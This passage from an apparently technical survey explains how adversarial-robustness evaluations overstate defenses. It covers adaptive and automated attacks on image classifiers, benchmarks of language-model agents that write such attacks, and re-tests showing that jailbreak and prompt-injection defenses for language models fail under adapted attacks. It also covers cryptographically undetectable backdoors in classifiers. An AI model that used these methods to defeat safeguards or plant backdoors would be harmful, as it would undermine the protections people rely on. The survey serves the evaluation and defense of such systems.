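It is therefore unknown how much of the difference between 18.50% and 0.16% comes from the attack and how much from the network. Each row on its own shows an overstatement of more than 40 points. On the ResNet-18, the defense also removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training gives the version with ReLUs.

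### A loss that misleads even a perfect optimizer

Better optimization would not have been enough to break some of the other defenses. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. An attack that uses an inconsistent loss can find the highest value in the whole ball of allowed perturbations and still miss an adversarial example.

Their clearest case is a defense that trains a separate detector for each class. They had expected this defense to withstand their attacks, because it was simple and its designers had tested it carefully. The score h_i(x) is high when detector i accepts image x as a genuine member of class i. In one version, the defense predicts the class with the highest score and rejects the image if that score is below a threshold. The designers' adaptive attack maximized the highest score of any wrong class:

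L(x′) = max_(i≠y) h_i(x′).

This loss ignores the score of the correct class y, which may rise even further. The table gives an invented example with a threshold of 3.

| Altered image | Correct class's score | Highest wrong score | Designers' loss | Wrong score minus correct score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 | −3 | correct prediction |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | wrong prediction, not rejected |

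If these are the best two images the attack can reach, a perfect optimizer returns image 1 and the tester counts the original as robust.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced the loss with one for each wrong class t:

L_t(x′) = h_t(x′) − max_(i≠t) h_i(x′).

For each of the nine wrong classes t, the attack runs 100 steps of PGD. It raises L_t to slightly above zero, so that the defense predicts t, and then raises h_t alone, so that the defense does not reject the image. With the threshold set to reject 5% of unchanged images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

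In the other version, an ordinary classifier makes the prediction, and only the detector for the predicted class can reject it. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. Raising that score did not help when it belonged to a class the classifier had not predicted. A similar correction reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

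Tramèr and colleagues did not test the new losses without also attacking nine classes separately, so part of these drops may come from that change. They think the defense's accuracy is unlikely to fall much lower, because increasing the attack to 200 steps and 10 restarts lowered it by only about one more point and nothing in the defense's design suggests gradient masking. They acknowledge that this is not a proof.

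A detector called The Odds are Odd also looked effective because the attack used to test it had an inconsistent objective. The detector adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change, and its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. PGD tends to produce images on which the model is unusually confident, while attacks that look for the smallest change produce images close to the decision boundary, where noise easily alters the prediction. The detector can recognize both kinds. Its designers averaged PGD's gradients over the noise, but the attack still pushed the model toward excessive confidence.

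Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image x_t from another class and minimized

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

where z(x) is the list of logits for image x. An altered image with the same logits as an ordinary one has an ordinary level of confidence. The detector caught 17% of these images, or 10% in a more expensive version with ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged this new objective over the noise, the detector caught none, and the classifier was wrong on every image.

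A loss can nevertheless work well without being consistent. The defense EMPIR takes a majority vote of three networks, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' probabilities. If two networks give a wrong class a probability of 0.55 and the correct class 0.45, while the third is certain of the correct class, the vote is wrong but the average gives the correct class 0.63. Tramèr and colleagues knew about this problem but tried the simple loss first. It reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they did not look for a better one.

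### Defenses that do extra work for each image

RobustBench excludes defenses that run an optimization procedure every time they classify an image, to clean the image or adjust the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, designed separate attacks for nine such defenses. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 (2/255 in the second row). The fourth column gives the same network's accuracy under attack without the defense.

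| Defense | Published | Adapted attack | Without the defense | Time to classify an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE layer | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Correction of internal activations | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59 times |
| Counter-attack on all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
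| One-step purification | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 times |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Contrastive purification | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Score-based purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |

Every figure fell, but the attack caused only part of the drop in the second row. Croce and colleagues trained their own model because no trained model was public, and its accuracy was already 34.5% under an attack like the designers', which did not take the defense into account.

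Four of the defenses scored below the network they were meant to protect. Three of them scored only 1 to 2 points lower, or 10 to 20 images out of 1,000, which is weak evidence of harm. AID-purifier scored 5.5 points lower, which is stronger evidence.

Several of the original tests attacked the unprotected network and then showed the altered images to the full defense. Some designers used AutoAttack, which by default returns the original image when it fails. It often fails on an already robust network, so many of the images shown to the defense were unchanged. For the neural ODE layer, transferring AutoAttack's output left accuracy at 60.9%. Croce and colleagues instead transferred the highest-loss version of each image, even if it had not fooled the unprotected network, and accuracy fell to 52.2%.

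The anti-adversary defense changes each image to increase the network's confidence in the class it already predicts. This almost never changes a decision, so the defense can hardly make the network more robust, even in principle. But it flattens the loss, which defeats attacks that rely on confidence scores. Under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defense. Adversarial examples made on the unprotected network lowered accuracy to 63.7%, so even the re-measured value in the table is about 3 points too high.

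Self-supervised purification repeatedly adjusts an image before classifying it. The attack on this defense averaged the gradients at the intermediate images, which pushed the whole sequence towards a wrong answer instead of only the final image.

Score-based purification is the only defense in the table that still seems to add much robustness. It adds noise to the image, removes it in ten steps with a learned model, and averages the predictions from ten such runs. Its designers had attacked it with BPDA, but Croce and colleagues noticed that the real gradient was available. They averaged 200 gradients at each step to reduce the effect of the noise, and accuracy under attack fell from 69.71% to 33.7%. The unprotected network's accuracy under attack is 0%, so purification appears to protect about a third of the images. But this attack had only ten steps, and a longer one might find more adversarial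 examples.

DiffPure, a randomized defense that removes noise, works in a similar way. Its measured accuracy more than doubled when Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the majority vote over repeated runs was wrong, rather than if a single answer was wrong. A re-evaluation of such a defense therefore has to state how it counts successful attacks as well as which attack it uses.

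### How much the result depends on the attacker

The main objection to adaptive attacks is that their results depend on who carries them out. With the ensemble diversity defense, for example, a tester could have stopped when accuracy under attack fell to 26%, 10% or 5%, depending on their patience and knowledge of other attacks. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack partly to make evaluation as independent of the user as possible.

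Limits on computation also restrict what experts can test. Tramèr and colleagues did not run further restarts against mixup inference because each one took too much computation. They left one adversarially trained version of ME-Net untested because training it would have taken around ten years on a single processor. Their figures of 43.9% for mixup inference and 37% for the detector defense therefore reflect different amounts of effort and cannot establish which defense is more robust.

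A standard test can find more failures than an attack designed by hand. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of ME-Net with adversarial training to 32%, while the randomized version of AutoAttack reduced it to 26.3%. The two teams may have tested different versions of the defense, because they started from slightly different accuracies, 50% and 52.8%.

Anyone who has the model can check that an attack works, however much skill it took to find. Tramèr and colleagues offered their code or adversarial examples to the designers of all thirteen defenses. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied, and all twelve accepted that the attacks worked.

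This reply settles whether a low figure is valid, but two valid figures may still not be comparable. A leaderboard can use the lowest valid figure for each model, as RobustBench does, but a model that no expert has tried to break may then rank above one that several have studied. The check is also more complicated for randomized defenses and detectors, because the parties first have to agree on how many runs to allow or how many unchanged images the detector may reject.

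Attacks on privacy have the same weakness, and their success is harder to verify. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) studied attacks that reconstruct people's faces from a network trained on their photographs. Researchers usually test defenses against these attacks with one standard attack and fixed settings. Smith and colleagues changed the standard attack's loss function and raised its learning rate tenfold. For one defense, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognized as the right person rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. For a network with no defense, it rose from 82.3% to 96.9%, so the standard attack had been too weak even against an undefended network.

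These percentages also depend on the classifier used to judge the faces. For one adversarially trained network, a standard classifier recognized 43.0% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained classifier recognized 90.1% of the same images. Checking an adversarial example against a deterministic model doesn't require a second classifier, because the label and the limit on the change are fixed in advance.

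## Automated and open-ended searches for better attacks

An expert who adapts an attack to a defense spends much of the time on trial and error, such as testing another loss or more steps, and a computer could do some of this work. But Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen case studies that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen defenses. This is good evidence against using one fixed attack on every defense, but a program might still be able to choose a different attack for each one.

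### A search over the parts of an attack

In 2021, Yao, Bielik and colleagues presented a program of this kind in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They had noticed that attacks designed by hand mostly reuse the same parts, which they divided into three groups.

- **Attack algorithm.** The program can choose from eight attacks, including PGD, Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack, and set their parameters. It can also repeat an attack from random starting points, average gradients for randomized defenses, or run several attacks in sequence.
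- **Loss.** There are five basic losses, including cross-entropy and the DLR loss. The program can apply them to logits or to probabilities, and it can aim at a particular wrong class or at any wrong class.
- **Network transformation.** The program can make a copy of the network that is easier to attack. It can remove any layer whose input and output have the same size, or use BPDA to replace a layer's gradient with that of a simpler function.

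The program uses the altered copy only to create images, then tests each image on the original network, so every success is a real adversarial example.

The number of possible combinations is enormous, so the program searches in stages.

1. Choose a transformation by running Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss on different altered copies of the network.
2. Try 64 combinations of attack, parameters and loss on 100 images. A statistical model of the results so far proposes each new combination.
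3. Test the best 16 combinations on 200 images and the best 4 of those on 400, then keep the winner.
4. Set aside the images that the winner breaks, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the rest until there are three attacks.

The first round of steps 2 and 3 needs 11,200 runs on single images. Testing all 64 combinations on 10,000 images would need 640,000.

The best BPDA substitute can differ even between similar-looking defenses. With the simplest substitute, which returns its input unchanged, Auto-PGD reduced the accuracy of a defense based on thermometer encoding to 18.5%. With a small neural network trained to imitate the encoding, it reduced accuracy to 3.7%. For a defense that uses JPEG compression, the simplest substitute produced the stronger attack, leaving accuracy at 9.6%, compared with 14.9% for a trained network.

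### Results on 24 defenses

Yao and colleagues compared their search with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 models. They added BPDA to AutoAttack so that it could also attack defenses without useful gradients. With its normal time limits, the search measured lower accuracy under attack than AutoAttack for 21 models and higher accuracy for three, by at most 0.37 points. The median drop was 0.4 points, but the drop was more than 3 points for nine models.

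| Defense | Limit | AutoAttack | Search | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 4/255 | 44.78% | 44.69% | −0.09 |
| Highest-scoring RobustBench model in the test | 8/255 | 62.80% | 62.79% | −0.01 |
| Input transformations | 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% | −10.16 |
| JEM with JPEG compression and distorted outputs | 8/255 | 15.27% | 5.24% | −10.03 |
| Adversarially trained network with random rotation | 8/255 | 49.53% | 41.99% | −7.54 |
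| Rejection of low-confidence images | 0.03 | 77.64% | 39.54% | −38.10 |

The scores of the five leading RobustBench models in the test changed by at most 0.08 points. This agrees with other evidence that AutoAttack works well on adversarially trained networks, but it is weaker support than it seems, because every attack the search found for these models was a variation of Auto-PGD. Both tests would probably have missed an adversarial example that Auto-PGD can't reach.

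Three of the nine large drops occurred on models that Yao and colleagues built themselves by adding a component to an existing classifier. In the fourth row of the table, for example, the unmodified classifier had 5.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the added components seemed to triple its robustness. The search found that removing the layer that distorts the outputs made the network easy to attack, and almost all the apparent gain disappeared. Such cases are good tests of the search, but they don't show how often published defenses fail.

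Yao and colleagues also compared the search with attacks that experts had designed by hand, in three cases where the search could not pick the expert's method from its list.

- The designers of the defense that rejects low-confidence images had reduced its accuracy to 36.9% with their own adaptive attack, and to 31.6% by adding gradient-free attacks. A sequence of three attacks from the search left 39.54%, but a sequence of eight left 26.87%.
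- For k-winners-take-all with adversarial training, Yao and colleagues removed the kind of attack that Tramèr and colleagues had used to reach 0.16%. The search found a different attack that reached 2.31%, compared with 5.40% for AutoAttack.
- Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of a defense with a detector to 0%. The search reached 3.07%.

The program beat the experts once and came within about 3 points of them twice. Yao and colleagues say they automated only part of the process, because the program can combine known techniques but not invent new ones.

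### Agents that write their own attacks

A language model that can write and run code can build attacks without being restricted to a list of parts. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents built on such models can break a defense without human help.

For the March 2025 preprint of the work, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched for defenses in 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years. Automatic filters reduced these to 1,652 possible defense papers, and manual checks left 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. They reproduced 46 papers, which gave 51 implementations, and added 24 defenses from a self-study course whose creators had rewritten published defenses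 in simple code for teaching.

For each defense, the agent can receive the paper, the source code, a working program that computes the defense's output, 1,000 images, and a limit on how much each image may be changed. It must return altered versions of the images within that limit, and may use any method to produce them. Carlini and colleagues suggest counting a defense as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

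In the version published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the teaching defenses but only 37% of the real ones. For single models, success on the teaching defenses was a poor guide to success on research code. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the teaching defenses and 30% of the real ones, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% and 13%. The preprint's figures are lower, with the best single agent on each set breaking 75% of the teaching defenses and 21% of the real ones.

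Many of the failures had little to do with robustness. The preprint divides an attack into four tasks and counts how many of the 51 real defenses an agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed each task for.

| Task | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense in a form the attack can use | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Carry out a successful single-step attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a successful attack with many steps | 11 |

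Of the 40 surviving defenses, 20 survived because the agent never got the code into a usable form. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. Other failures were closer to the problem Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. The agent never found the right correction when it could follow the gradients but they did not lead to adversarial examples.

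The threshold also lowers the success rate. A defense with a clean accuracy of 87% and an R of 50% will never count as broken, because even a perfect attacker cannot push its accuracy below 43.5%. The best possible score on the real defenses is therefore unknown and may be well below 100%. On the other hand, some implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned, and Carlini and colleagues warn that breaking one does not prove that the original defense is ineffective.

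The benchmark's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude Sonnet 3.7, from 2025. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so current ones could probably do far better than 37%. *Claudini* (2026) reports that a language-model agent wrote attack algorithms that outperformed more than thirty published ones.

The claim from 2020 is therefore too strong. An attack still has to suit the defense, but a program can do much of the adapting.

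### The same error in defenses of language models

Developers also build defenses for language models, some to stop users from obtaining harmful answers and others to stop instructions hidden in a document from taking control of the model. Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A low rate, like a high robust accuracy, can overstate robustness because a better attack might have succeeded more often.

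The threat model for language models is harder to state than for images, because there is no simple equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on language models deals with less clearly defined problems than earlier work on small changes to images. It can also be hard to tell whether an attack has succeeded, because the automatic judge is often another model that can make mistakes.

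In October 2025, researchers re-tested twelve defenses for language models with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the papers that introduced the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. One defended model had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but the adapted attack succeeded 96% of the time.

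A defense can also get credit for stopping a fixed attack that would have failed without it. When the researchers tested one model without any defense, the standard fixed attack never succeeded, while their automated search succeeded 75% of the time. If a developer added a defense to this model and measured a 0% success rate with the fixed attack, the result wouldn't show whether the defense worked.

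The researchers also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which people tried to defeat defended models in 40 challenges. Contestants succeeded in all 40. In 29 scenarios, their results can be compared with those of the automated search, which was allowed up to 800 queries per scenario. The search succeeded in 20 of the 29 (69%), while at least one contestant succeeded in each.

The human results show that all 29 scenarios were vulnerable. The search missed nine of them, so its success rate on vulnerable cases, written s earlier, was 69%. Its results usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so a tester without the human results might have concluded that those nine scenarios were safe.

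The comparison between people and the search is unfair, though, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search ran once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. More runs of the search might have closed part of the gap.

### How the figure depends on search effort

Athalye and colleagues require a strong defense to resist future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones. R covers both by definition, but empirical robust accuracy depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for attacks.

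Let c be the effort spent on each image, and let F(c) be the share of vulnerable images on which a search with that effort succeeds. F(c) takes the place of s in the earlier formula, which gives

R_A(c) = C − F(c) · (C − R),

where C is clean accuracy. Suppose C is 90%, R is 40%, and the effort that a tester can afford finds adversarial examples for 60% of the vulnerable images. The measured figure is 60%. If search later becomes cheaper and the same budget finds 90% of them, the figure falls to 45%, although the model is the same. An attacker benefits from cheaper search too, so a figure measured when a model was released can become misleading while the model is still in use.

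Yao and colleagues give real examples for two defenses, which they retested with a larger budget. The times below are for one graphics processor and include the search for the attacks.

| Defense | Test | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 2.6 hours | 64.91% |
| | Search, normal time limit | 4.7 hours | 63.56% |
| | Search, up to 30 seconds per image and attack | 63.8 hours | 17.70% |
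| Rejection of low-confidence images, 0.03 | AutoAttack | 1.7 hours | 77.64% |
| | Search for three attacks | 6.7 hours | 39.54% |
| | Search for eight attacks | 14.4 hours | 26.87% |

For k-winners-take-all, the normal search lowered the figure by only 1.35 points, which could easily have been mistaken for convergence. The larger budget lowered it by another 46 points. F(c) can stay almost flat over a wide range and then rise steeply, and the rise can't be predicted from results at low effort.

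According to the *AutoAdvExBench* preprint, its agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, far less than a researcher's time. A tester can therefore afford many independent attempts on a defense that no expert would have found worth attacking.

A fixed test such as AutoAttack, which dates from 2020, applies the same procedure every year. This makes it useful for comparing models, but real attackers will use newer methods. Comparing an older defense fairly with a newer one requires running the same modern search for attacks on both.

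Testers could also report their effort alongside the result. Carlini and colleagues set no limit on resources in their benchmark, but they encourage people to report failed attempts, running time and cost. For an automated search, testers could add the date, the hardware, the methods the program was allowed to combine and the number of combinations it tried. For an agent, they could report the exact model and the number of independent runs, and for human attackers, how many people took part, how long they worked and what they knew about the defense. Reporting accuracy at several levels of effort would help even more, because if accuracy is still falling at the largest budget, the figure is not final.

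Hours alone are a poor measure of effort, because what a program finds in an hour depends on what it searches through. When Yao and colleagues made their search space four times as large by adding random attacks and useless losses, the program needed 1.5 times as long to find equally strong attacks. When they instead kept the original space and halved the search time, the models' accuracy under attack was at most 0.4 points higher. A researcher giving a full account of the k-winners-take-all network could report that its robust accuracy was at most 63.56% in 2021, after a search that tried 64 combinations for each of three attacks and took 4.7 hours on one RTX 2080 Ti processor. Readers could then see how little computation the figure is based on.

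## Tests that plant a known weakness and check whether the attack finds it

A record of hours and hardware shows how long a search ran, but not whether it could have found the adversarial examples that exist. To test that, researchers can look for results that a working attack should not produce, or run the attack on a model with a known weakness.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking.

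| Result | Why a working attack should not produce it |
|---|---|
| An attack with one step succeeds more often than an attack with many | Further steps can correct a bad first one, so the longer attack has probably become stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can also run every black-box attack |
| An attack with no limit on the change leaves accuracy above 0% | The attacker may replace the image with one from another class |
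| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients found none | Gradients should lead to them more easily than 100,000 random guesses do |
| A much larger limit barely raises the success rate | The larger ball contains every adversarial example in the smaller one, and usually many more |

Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case of masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) shows how much the list can miss. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 unless stated otherwise. SPSA is a black-box attack.

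| Training method | One step | PGD | SPSA | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |

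The network trained with gradient clipping, which limits the size of each weight update, shows none of the four signs in the table, yet PGD overstated its robustness by 11.5 points. For feature scattering, the only sign is a half-point lead for the black-box attack, which could easily be noise, yet PGD overstated robustness by at least 28.5 points. Gomes identified both as masked because accuracy fell so far between the one-step attack and AutoAttack, but a tester who has run AutoAttack already has the lower figure.

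Gomes also looked for measures of masking that take less computation. One of the two that worked best is the cosine similarity between the change made by a one-step attack and the change made by PGD. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The network in the first row scored 0.72, feature scattering 0.48 and gradient clipping 0.12. However, an undefended network scored only 0.06, although PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. A low score therefore shows that the first gradient is a poor guide to the change PGD ends up making, but it doesn't show that the accuracy measured with PGD is too high.

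### Indicators recorded during the attack

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) examined the attack's progress as well as its final result. They defined six indicators of failure, each with a suggested correction.

| Indicator | When it is triggered | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | BPDA |
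| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average at random points within a distance of 0.001 | Average over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later image that is not one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss comes in the last 10 steps | More steps or a larger step size |
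| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the defense | Attack the whole defense |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit | Change the loss |

Silent success is a plain programming fault, and Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most used attack libraries.

When the indicators were applied to seven defenses, using 100 images for each, every original evaluation triggered at least one. Correcting the evaluations lowered measured accuracy from between 32% and 95% to between 0% and 9%. Two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of ordinary adversarial training, triggered none. For k-winners-take-all, two indicators remained active after the corrections lowered accuracy from 67% to 9%, which suggests that 9% was still too high.

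An indicator's alarm can also be hard to interpret. In a further test, the last indicator was triggered on all six published robust models, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that the evaluations of these models were unreliable. One of the six was the network trained with extra unlabelled images, on which Auto-PGD failed for three or four images out of ten even with no limit on the perturbation size. But when Gomes attacked a model from the same paper as that network, using PGD with no limit, accuracy fell to 0%. The alarm therefore exposed a weakness of Auto-PGD at very large distances, and its result at 8/255 may still have been close to correct.

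Even if no indicator is triggered, a stronger attack may still exist. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can expose known kinds of faults but cannot prove that a program has no faults.

### A defense that passed all five checks

Researchers nevertheless use the warning signs as proof that a defense does not mask gradients. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, added a second network that tries to correct the first one's answers under attack. They ran all five checks on CIFAR-10:

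- One step of PGD left 76.81% accuracy, and 40 steps left 44.83%.
- Images made on another network left 70.13%, so the black-box attack was weaker.
- PGD with practically no limit left 0%.
- For images that PGD had failed to break, 100,000 random points in the ball contained no adversarial example.
- Accuracy fell from 44.83% to 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% as the limit doubled from 8/255 to 64/255.

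They concluded that their method does not use gradient masking. But the same paper reports that accuracy under AutoAttack was only 39.43%, so the PGD figure was at least 5.4 points too high even though it had passed the checks. The defense's apparent advantage over ordinary adversarial training also shrank, from 2.45 points under PGD to 0.42 points under AutoAttack, which is less than the variation between training runs.

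Two other results in the paper are more worrying. When changes were limited by Euclidean distance, accuracy was 43.17% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 10.63% under an attack called DDN. If both attacks kept to the stated limit, the Carlini-Wagner figure was at least 32 points too high. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0% on the network with ordinary adversarial training, which suggests that the added component obstructs this attack. The five checks could not reveal the problem because Zhou and colleagues ran them with other attacks.

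Most of the checks compare an attack with a weaker version of itself or with a different, weaker attack. An attack that misses a third of the vulnerable images can still beat one step of PGD, random guessing and transferred images, and improve as the limit grows. A poor evaluation can therefore pass the same checks that a sound one should pass.

### How to plant an adversarial example

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more direct test. The test alters the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists for each image, then checks whether the original attack finds it. Most image classifiers compute a list of features and pass it to a final linear layer, which turns the features into class scores. The test keeps everything except this last layer. For each test image, it works as follows.

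1. Draw 999 random images from the inside of the allowed ball. Label these and the original image 0.
2. Draw one random image from a corner of the ball, where every colour value has changed by the full limit. Label it 1.
3. Compute the model's features for all 1,001 images.
4. Train a new linear layer to separate the two labels. If it cannot do so without error, skip the test image.
5. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover a similar range to the original model's, because some attacks fail when logits are very large or small.
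6. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the new two-class model.

The new model labels the original image 0 and the corner image 1, and the corner image is within the limit. R is therefore 0% for the altered models, so any accuracy that remains after the attack equals the attack gap. The test's score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 95%.

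They also try random points on each altered model to see how easy the test is. If random points succeed almost as often as the attack, a high score is little evidence that the attack is strong.

The tester can make the test harder by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted image. Suppose the new layer gives the planted image a value of 4 and none of the other images a value above 2. Any threshold between 2 and 4 separates them. At a threshold of 3, many images in the ball besides these may also count as adversarial. Raising the threshold to 3.998 leaves far fewer, and the attack has to get much closer to the planted image's value.

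Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If random points then succeed nearly as often, the attack has not passed. They warn against requiring attacks to pass the hardest version, because the planted example may be harder to find than natural ones, so a good attack could fail.

A model with a detector that rejects suspicious images needs two tests. In the first, the detector must accept the planted image. The detector may reject very little on the new two-class problem, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass this test. The second test therefore requires the attack to find an adversarial example that the detector rejects.

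### Results on thirteen evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. Eleven evaluations failed, but all thirteen had overstated robustness, so the test missed two.

Other researchers had already broken eleven of the thirteen defenses, and it is easier to design a test that flags known failures than to predict new ones. The other two cases are therefore the best evidence for the method.

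The first was a defense trained with guidance from a teacher network. The original attack found only 4% of the planted examples. Zimmermann and colleagues then found in the code that some of the model's internal statistics kept changing during the attack. When they froze these statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found all of the planted examples, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

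The second was a detector called ML-LOO. The original attack on it ignored the detector and scored 26% on the first test and 63% on the reversed one. A new attack that also imitated the features of an ordinary image scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The two flawed evaluations passed the test for different reasons. The attack on EMPIR, the ensemble that takes a majority vote, tried to change the model's prediction instead of moving it away from the correct label. If the model was already wrong about an image, the attack could correct the mistake. The altered models are always right about the original image, so the test could not expose this error. For feature scattering, random points succeeded on more than 75% of the altered models, but Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder. The warning signs had also nearly missed this defense.

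They also ran the test on the improved attacks that had broken each defense. Nine passed and four failed. The four that failed had still lowered accuracy considerably, so failing the test doesn't mean that an attack is useless. But they may have missed many adversarial examples. The designers of one of the four, the attack on mixup inference, had said that it could be improved.

### Planted examples that attacks cannot find

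Planted weaknesses can also test verifiers, whose proofs supply the lower bound on R. A verifier usually tries a quick attack before attempting a proof, so the planted example has to be one that this attack misses. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to contain such examples. The networks sort lists of 10 to 75 random numbers into two classes.

For each network, they chose ten inputs and planted a random altered version of each, close to the edge of the allowed ball. They then trained the network on the sum of two losses. One pushes the wrong class's score on each planted input above the correct class's, but only by 0.01, because a larger lead would make the input easier for attacks to find. The other is an adversarial training loss, which removes the adversarial examples that PGD can find.

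These goals conflict, because learning to resist one change can undo what the network learned about earlier ones. The training therefore reused the changes that PGD had found in the last 300 passes through the data. In a comparison on four settings, training with only the newest changes produced no hidden examples.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked every network with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted examples. On one network with 25 input values and a perturbation limit of 0.5, the planted examples were on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point. A cube that extends this far around a planted example fills about 10^−82 of the region of allowed perturbations, so a random start has practically no chance of landing in it.

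Any proof of robustness for one of the 206 cases must be false. Three of the four verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested returned such proofs:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT returned false proofs on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces groups of neighbouring values by their mean. Both tools used a library that wrongly assumed that these groups never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers have since corrected it.
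- The 2023 version of Marabou returned false proofs for 29 of the 30 planted cases on three other networks. Its developers suspect a problem with an external solver, but the cause is unknown.

The planted cases do not catch every bug, however. Zhou and colleagues deliberately made two verifiers unsound by shrinking the ranges that the verifiers compute. On four networks, the first false proof appeared only when the ranges were between 26% and 50% too small, so the planted cases would have missed a smaller error of the same type.

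### Classifiers that no efficient test can expose

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient test can reveal every hidden weakness, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as most researchers believe. In the paper's scenario, a dishonest trainer keeps a secret key and can use it to change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer.

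Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. One part of the input serves as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model changes its answer. To fool the model, the trainer slightly alters the second part to make it a valid signature.

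This construction works for any classifier and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the altered and original models differ, even with access to all the code. A person who reads the code might still notice the signature check.

The second construction hides the weakness from someone who can inspect every weight. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first weights are random. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every feature, and therefore the decision. Telling these weights apart from ordinary random weights would require solving lattice problems that much of post-quantum cryptography depends on. A version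 for ReLU networks relies on the hardness of finding a planted clique, a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network.

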